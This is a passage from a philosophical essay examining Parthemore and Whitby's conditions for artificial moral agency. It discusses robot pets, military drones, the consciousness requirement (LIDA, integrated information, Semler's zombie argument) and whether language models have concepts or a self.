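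The theory has had little empirical testing. Parthemore accepts that nobody can observe concepts directly, but thinks that indirect evidence can count for or against a theory of them. In 2015 he was planning two pilot studies, one with people working alone and one with small groups. Participants would draw maps with Charley, with an ordinary mind-mapping program, or with pen and paper. If Charley's users needed less instruction, worked faster and produced maps that others could read more easily, that would support the theory, but only weakly, since people can find a spreadsheet easy to use without thinking in rows and columns. Parthemore also mentions a test that he and Whitby had suggested in 2013, a statistical analysis of word use in large collections of text.

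Gärdenfors's original theory has done somewhat better. It predicts that most concepts are convex, and an analysis of colour terms in 110 languages supports this. But Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023), in *Conceptualization for intended action*, call this the theory's one clear testable claim, and say that the theory as a whole can't yet be tested. Most other theories based on prototypes make the same prediction. Findings about colour terms are also weak evidence about concepts such as "lie" or "promise".

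Even an accurate map of an agent's concepts would not settle whether the agent is responsible. A con man probably has a more detailed map of lying than most honest people, and he is responsible for his lies. A dictionary-maker's database could contain the same distinctions and be responsible for nothing. The difference must come from something other than how their concepts are arranged, such as the con man's awareness that he is the one lying. There is also no point on any map where responsibility begins. Parthemore and Whitby want to chart the "nature and extent" of moral agency, which suggests that it comes in degrees, but a parent whose small son has lied still has to decide whether to blame him.

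### Robot dogs and military robots

Treating the robot dog AIBO as if it were a moral agent is an example of what Parthemore and Whitby call taking a moral stance. They say an artefact can resemble a living thing in its appearance, its behaviour and the role people give it, and that appearance matters least. AIBO doesn't look much like a dog, but it behaves a little like one, and Sony sold it as a kind of pet. They condemn kicking it mainly because the kicker, or somebody else, could have the sort of relationship with it that people have with dogs. They think kicking it is worse than kicking a laptop for the same reason.

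Parthemore and Whitby think kicking a robot dog is wrong in itself, so they don't rely on the familiar argument that people who do it will go on to kick real dogs. As evidence that a machine's resemblance to a living thing affects people, they cite the early chatbot Eliza, whose users confided in it and were angry when others interrupted. People also responded warmly to Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, even when they knew the tricks its designers were using.

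These cases show that people find it hard not to react to machines as if they were alive, but not that anyone ought to react that way. If the robot feels nothing and kicking it leads to no further cruelty, it is hard to say what is wrong with the kick. Perhaps it expresses contempt for something valuable, as spitting on a photograph of a friend's dead mother does. The emphasis on roles does at least help with some cases. An engineer who kicks a robot dog to test its balance isn't treating it as a pet, and few people would call her cruel.

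Parthemore and Whitby take the opposite view of military robots, saying that people should resist the urge to take a moral stance toward them. A Predator drone doesn't resemble an animal, so they consider damaging one roughly as bad as damaging a laptop. But a drone does seem to act by itself. Engineers call a robot "autonomous" when nobody is directly controlling it at that moment, while philosophers usually mean something far more demanding, which may include self-awareness. People who confuse the two meanings may blame the machine. Parthemore and Whitby also object to news reports that someone was "killed by a drone", since a soldier using a drone did the killing. They want armed forces to settle, ideally in advance, how the people involved share responsibility.

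The two verdicts are consistent because the pretence has different effects. Treating AIBO as if it mattered restrains its owner, whereas treating a drone as if it were to blame lets people escape blame. But the phrase "as if it were a moral agent" fits only the drone, because treating AIBO as if it mattered is treating it as a moral patient.

Research on public attitudes suggests that the worry about blame was justified. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment with participants from the United States, Japan and Germany, which found that people hold AI systems morally responsible. Participants also blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people tend to blame AI when it is in their own interest, and notes that accusing an AI doesn't carry the usual risk of wronging an innocent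 person.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents. Researchers had only recently developed a direct measure of this, so the review also included indirect signs such as blame. People's judgements depended on the machine's appearance and humanlike behaviour, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, including military settings. Overall, people seemed to credit machines with "partial" moral agency, whereas Parthemore and Whitby refuse to assign a military robot even partial responsibility. Neither the machine's appearance nor the observer's age affects whether the machine can move between moral principles and cases, so by Parthemore and Whitby's standard, people base their judgements partly on factors that are not evidence of moral agency.

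## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Parthemore and Whitby hold that a moral agent must be conscious. They do not list consciousness separately among their five conditions, but it follows from the third, because a moral agent needs concepts and they think no agent can have concepts without being conscious. In the companion paper they call concepts and consciousness "two sides of one coin", meaning that concepts require some level of consciousness, which itself requires some level of conceptually structured thought.

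### Concepts and consciousness

Parthemore and Whitby distinguish several levels of consciousness, from consciousness without reflection to full self-conscious awareness, and hold that even the lowest level involves concepts. A cat stalking a bird would presumably be near the bottom, and a man wondering whether his anger is fair would be at the top.

Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent has concepts and that an agent with concepts is conscious, so a moral agent is conscious. Their support for the second premise is brief. They say that however people define consciousness, people assume that conscious thought has parts that can recombine and that the thinker controls it. That is a reason to believe that a conscious agent has concepts, but the argument needs the converse.

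A thinker's control over her thoughts doesn't seem to establish the half of the premise that Parthemore and Whitby need. A woman who thinks about a fox when none is in sight is usually aware of doing so, but a chess program examines positions that aren't on the board, and few people would call it conscious. Parthemore and Whitby offer no other support for this half in the companion paper.

### LIDA and integrated information

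Some researchers were already claiming in 2012 to have built minimally conscious machines, though Parthemore and Whitby found them bolder at conferences than in print. One of two habits Parthemore and Whitby object to is equating consciousness with something easier to build or measure, such as φ, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's measure of integrated information. φ is roughly how much information a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. Torrance had pointed out that Tononi applies it to artificial systems as well as organisms, so anyone who accepts the measure can rank existing machines by it.

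Parthemore and Whitby don't explain why the equation is wrong, and such equations sometimes turn out to be right, as when physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas is a measure of how fast its molecules move. A better objection follows from the companion paper's claim that consciousness requires life. On that view, a grid of switches would not be conscious however high its φ. But a follower of Tononi could take the same grid as evidence that consciousness doesn't require life.

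The other habit is to leave unclear whether words such as "self" and "conscious" describe a machine literally. Parthemore and Whitby's main example is LIDA, a software model of human cognition by the computer scientist Stan Franklin and colleagues. LIDA follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes in the brain compete for attention and the winner's information goes out to all the others. As Wallach and colleagues, including Franklin, describe the software, LIDA senses its surroundings in each cycle and matches them with its memories. Small programs called attention codelets search the result for anything important and form coalitions. The strongest coalition wins the workspace, and LIDA broadcasts that coalition's contents to the whole system, which selects an action. Franklin estimated that people go through five to ten such cycles a second.

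Suppose a LIDA-based robot has to fetch lunch for its owner. One coalition proposes taking the nearest box from the office fridge. In a later cycle, that proposal may call up a rule against taking other people's food, and the objection may win the workspace in turn. Proposals and objections both weaken from cycle to cycle. The deliberation ends when no objection remains or time runs out, so the robot may still take the box if the proposal is strong and the objection is weak.

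Franklin and Uma Ramamurthy wrote that LIDA has a "volitional self" because it acts on deliberation, and that a LIDA-based robot with a further self system might be close to subjectively conscious. Parthemore and Whitby ask whether LIDA has a suitable body and surroundings, whether it is alive and whether it has the right sort of concepts. They call the answers unclear, but in their conclusion they reject the claim that any existing system is conscious in a useful sense. Rejecting it is reasonable only if the people making the claim bear the burden of proof.

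Parthemore and Whitby also repeat Zlatev's warning against confusing a model with the thing modelled. LIDA's designers named one part of its cycle the "consciousness phase", but the name is no evidence of what happens in that phase. The warning doesn't show that LIDA's broadcasts fall short of consciousness, however, because some people think consciousness is just this kind of broadcasting of information.

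Parthemore and Whitby concluded in July 2012 that no existing artefact was a moral agent. In LIDA's case, this conclusion applied more to a design than to a machine, since Wallach and colleagues had said in 2011 that nobody had fully implemented it.

### Other views of the requirement

Wallach and colleagues agree that a full moral agent would be conscious, but their reason is that consciousness is useful. Wallach suggests that it evolved to handle situations in which no instinct or habit takes over. An animal that sees a distant predator, for example, may have to keep watching to work out whether the predator is hungry or about to sleep. Moral decisions are often unclear in the same way. Wallach and colleagues accept that a machine without consciousness could make many simple moral decisions by applying rules. They also accept that LIDA might leave out phenomenal consciousness, in which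 case their "conscious" machine would have no experiences.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from two conditions that he regards as standard, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He includes the ability to form and use concepts in the second condition, as Parthemore and Whitby would, and argues that both presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. This is true of some blame, since scolding a robot to make it ashamed is pointless if it feels nothing. But people also blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame, because they want to be clear about who did wrong.

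In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) take a more radical approach, which they call "mind-less morality", and drop responsibility from moral agency altogether. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is morally good if all its actions stay within some threshold, and evil if any of them goes beyond it. A hospital pump that learned to adjust drug doses could meet this description, with the highest safe dose as its threshold.

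Parthemore and Whitby could agree with all of this and still deny that the pump is a moral agent in their sense. If the pump gives a fatal dose, Floridi and Sanders can call it evil, but the patient's family will want to know which person to blame.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, cites the 2013 paper as an example of the traditional view, which ties full moral agency to responsibility and therefore denies such agency to robots. Gogoshin is right about the tie to responsibility but overstates the paper's position on robots, since Parthemore and Whitby think an artificial moral agent is possible.

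Gogoshin thinks that holding people responsible requires much less than philosophers suppose. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment hurts, and he is more likely to turn up next time. He already knew that promises matter, so the resentment doesn't teach him that. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly shapes only behaviour, and that a robot that reliably kept moral rules could count as responsible. Parthemore and Whitby can answer that people might blame such a robot and be wrong to do so.

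### Semler's argument

Semler argues that a moral agent need not have phenomenal consciousness, which is the capacity to have experiences. Semler distinguishes this from access consciousness, which an agent has when its memory, reasoning and other systems can use a piece of information. A woman who touches a hot stove has access to the fact that her hand is on it, and she also feels pain. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing, would scream and pull its hand away without feeling pain. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness.

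The argument covers four capacities that moral agents need, beginning with action. On the standard theory, what an agent does is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. None of these states has to feel like anything. A traveller packs her passport partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is no particular feeling of believing it. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board, and intend to pick it up, without any particular feeling either.

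Semler says that having a concept, including a moral one, means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any, and the concept of a promise without knowing how a broken one feels. Pain is a harder case, and Semler admits that an agent without experience would lack part of the concept because it wouldn't know what pain feels like. But nobody has the whole of any concept, and people already think about other people's pain without feeling it. The agent could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, which Semler considers enough for it to know its obligations.

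Rodogno, one of the philosophers Semler answers, thinks nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, and compares the concept with "red". A blind woman with a device that detects light frequencies could sort objects by colour, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that she could still learn that blue calms people, and even how it does so in the brain. It would be odd to say she had no concept of colour.

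The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. If a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he must notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to take another because of it. Feelings often help people with all three. But an agent could learn from a report that someone was in pain, and people sometimes follow a moral argument even when their feelings oppose it.

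Moral understanding is the most difficult step. Semler relies on Hills's list of abilities, which concern explaining and drawing conclusions, and argues that none requires experience. Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's doctoral supervisors, disagrees. She thinks an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that a little experience adds little understanding. Having been sad doesn't give someone an understanding of depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels. A zombie that had injured someone could explain why this was wrong and offer compensation.

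These examples are weaker than they look, because the people in them are all conscious. Semler acknowledges this problem in the case of moral understanding, calls the claim partly speculative, and says the argument may only shift the burden of proof. The same problem affects the earlier steps. The traveller has a belief she doesn't feel, but she feels other things. Parthemore and Whitby can accept unfelt beliefs, since their premise is that an *agent* with concepts must be conscious at some level. Only the zombie tests that premise, and Semler assumes that a zombie would have concepts because it would use them as people do.

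Parthemore and Whitby are not well placed to object to this, however. In the companion paper, they say that possessing and successfully using a concept amounts to having certain abilities, which is close to Semler's account. To object, they would need to identify an ability that is part of having concepts and that no agent could have without experience, but they don't name one.

### Self-awareness and experience

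In the 2012 version of the companion paper, Parthemore and Whitby say outright that consciousness, and indeed self-consciousness, is a prerequisite for moral agency. Semler lists the 2013 paper and the companion paper's 2014 version among works that presuppose consciousness "more implicitly" than others, but that description is too weak for the argument in the 2012 version. Parthemore and Whitby leave implicit which kind of consciousness they mean, though it is probably phenomenal consciousness, at least in part. They ask which "cognitive and phenomenological capacities" (Torrance's phrase) a moral agent needs, and they cite a 2010 article on their theory of concepts, by Parthemore and A. F. Morse, whose title includes "the co-emergence of concepts and experience".

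Experience doesn't guarantee the self-conscious awareness that Parthemore and Whitby require. A mouse in pain has an experience but presumably no explicit concept of itself as a thinker. It is harder to say whether self-awareness can exist without experience. The man watching the security footage may feel ashamed when he recognizes his own coat, but he would know he was the culprit even without that feeling, and a zombie, which has no experiences, could apparently make the same discovery.

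Semler's four capacities don't include this kind of self-awareness, although it is the best supported of Parthemore and Whitby's conditions. Semler comes closest in a footnote about the philosopher Sebastián, who argues that moral agents need first-personal representations, such as the thought "I did that". Sebastián leaves open whether these require phenomenal consciousness. Semler challenges defenders of the consciousness requirement to name a further capacity that depends on experience. Self-awareness is probably Parthemore and Whitby's best candidate, but they would still have to show that it depends on experience.

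If Semler is right, Parthemore and Whitby can keep all five conditions. An agent without experiences could in principle belong to a community and have a body, be alive, use moral concepts, know that it was the one responsible, and communicate by signs. But they would have to give up the premise that concepts require consciousness, if they mean phenomenal consciousness. Their claim that life is a precondition for consciousness would also no longer be a reason to require life of a moral agent, so they would have to rely on the argument that things can matter only to living beings.

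Their theory of concepts allows a reply to Semler, though this is a reconstruction and they don't make the argument themselves. They hold that meaning must be meaning for the agent herself, and that all her other concepts depend on an implicit concept of self. So an agent with the concept of harm must grasp harm as something that could be bad for her. A machine for which nothing was good or bad could sort acts into harmful and harmless only by other people's standards, so it would have a model of the concept rather than the concept itself. Nothing can be good or bad from an agent's own point of view unless she has one, and having one is already a low level of consciousness.

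The last step of the argument is the weak one. Parthemore and Whitby hold that sugar matters to a bacterium, but they place consciousness above life in their order of conditions, so presumably not everything alive is conscious. They would have to explain why things can matter without any experience to a bacterium but not to an agent with concepts.

### Language models

Dropping the consciousness requirement doesn't by itself make any existing machine a moral agent. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis completed in January 2025, Semler argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that the language models and reinforcement learning systems of the time lacked mental states and moral understanding. Language models have become much more capable since then, so the second conclusion may need revisiting.

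The evidence on whether language models have concepts is mixed. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models learned logical concepts, combined them, and revised their guesses about hidden rules. The models matched how people learned these rules better than symbolic programs with built-in logic did. If this means that the models have concepts, Parthemore and Whitby's premise implies that they are conscious. Anyone who finds that hard to believe must reject the premise or deny that the models have concepts.

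There are two ways to deny that language models have concepts. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the concept-like features researchers find inside trained models fall far short of human concepts, which are hierarchical and combine freely. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models relate words to one another systematically, but argues that human concepts also depend on bodily experience and shared norms. This second argument fits Parthemore and Whitby's view better, since they already require a body and a community. But it also implies that well-structured thought isn't enough for having concepts, and they used structure to connect concepts with consciousness.

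Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) comes close to Parthemore and Whitby's position on the self. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must attribute its actions to itself and stand by them as commitments, and that a language model does neither, because it only turns inputs into probabilities for outputs. Keshet adds that choosing at random among those outputs doesn't make the model their author. The point about randomness is convincing. The rest of the argument is less convincing, because a complete description of a person's brain cells wouldn't include commitments either, and people still make them.

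Language models seem furthest from meeting the condition of life, though Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks they come close to being autopoietic. They already write code and training data used to make language models, which Hintze calls a first step towards producing their own components. But they don't make their own boundary the way a cell makes its membrane. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) uses a related condition, precariousness, which an artefact meets if it regulates what it needs to keep going. Personal AI agents that run continuously take part in conversation, but they don't meet this condition and have no body.

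"Close" seems too generous. A model that writes training data for its successor is more like a parent than a cell repairing its membrane, because the successor is a different model and the first model's parameters don't change. People also pay for the electricity.
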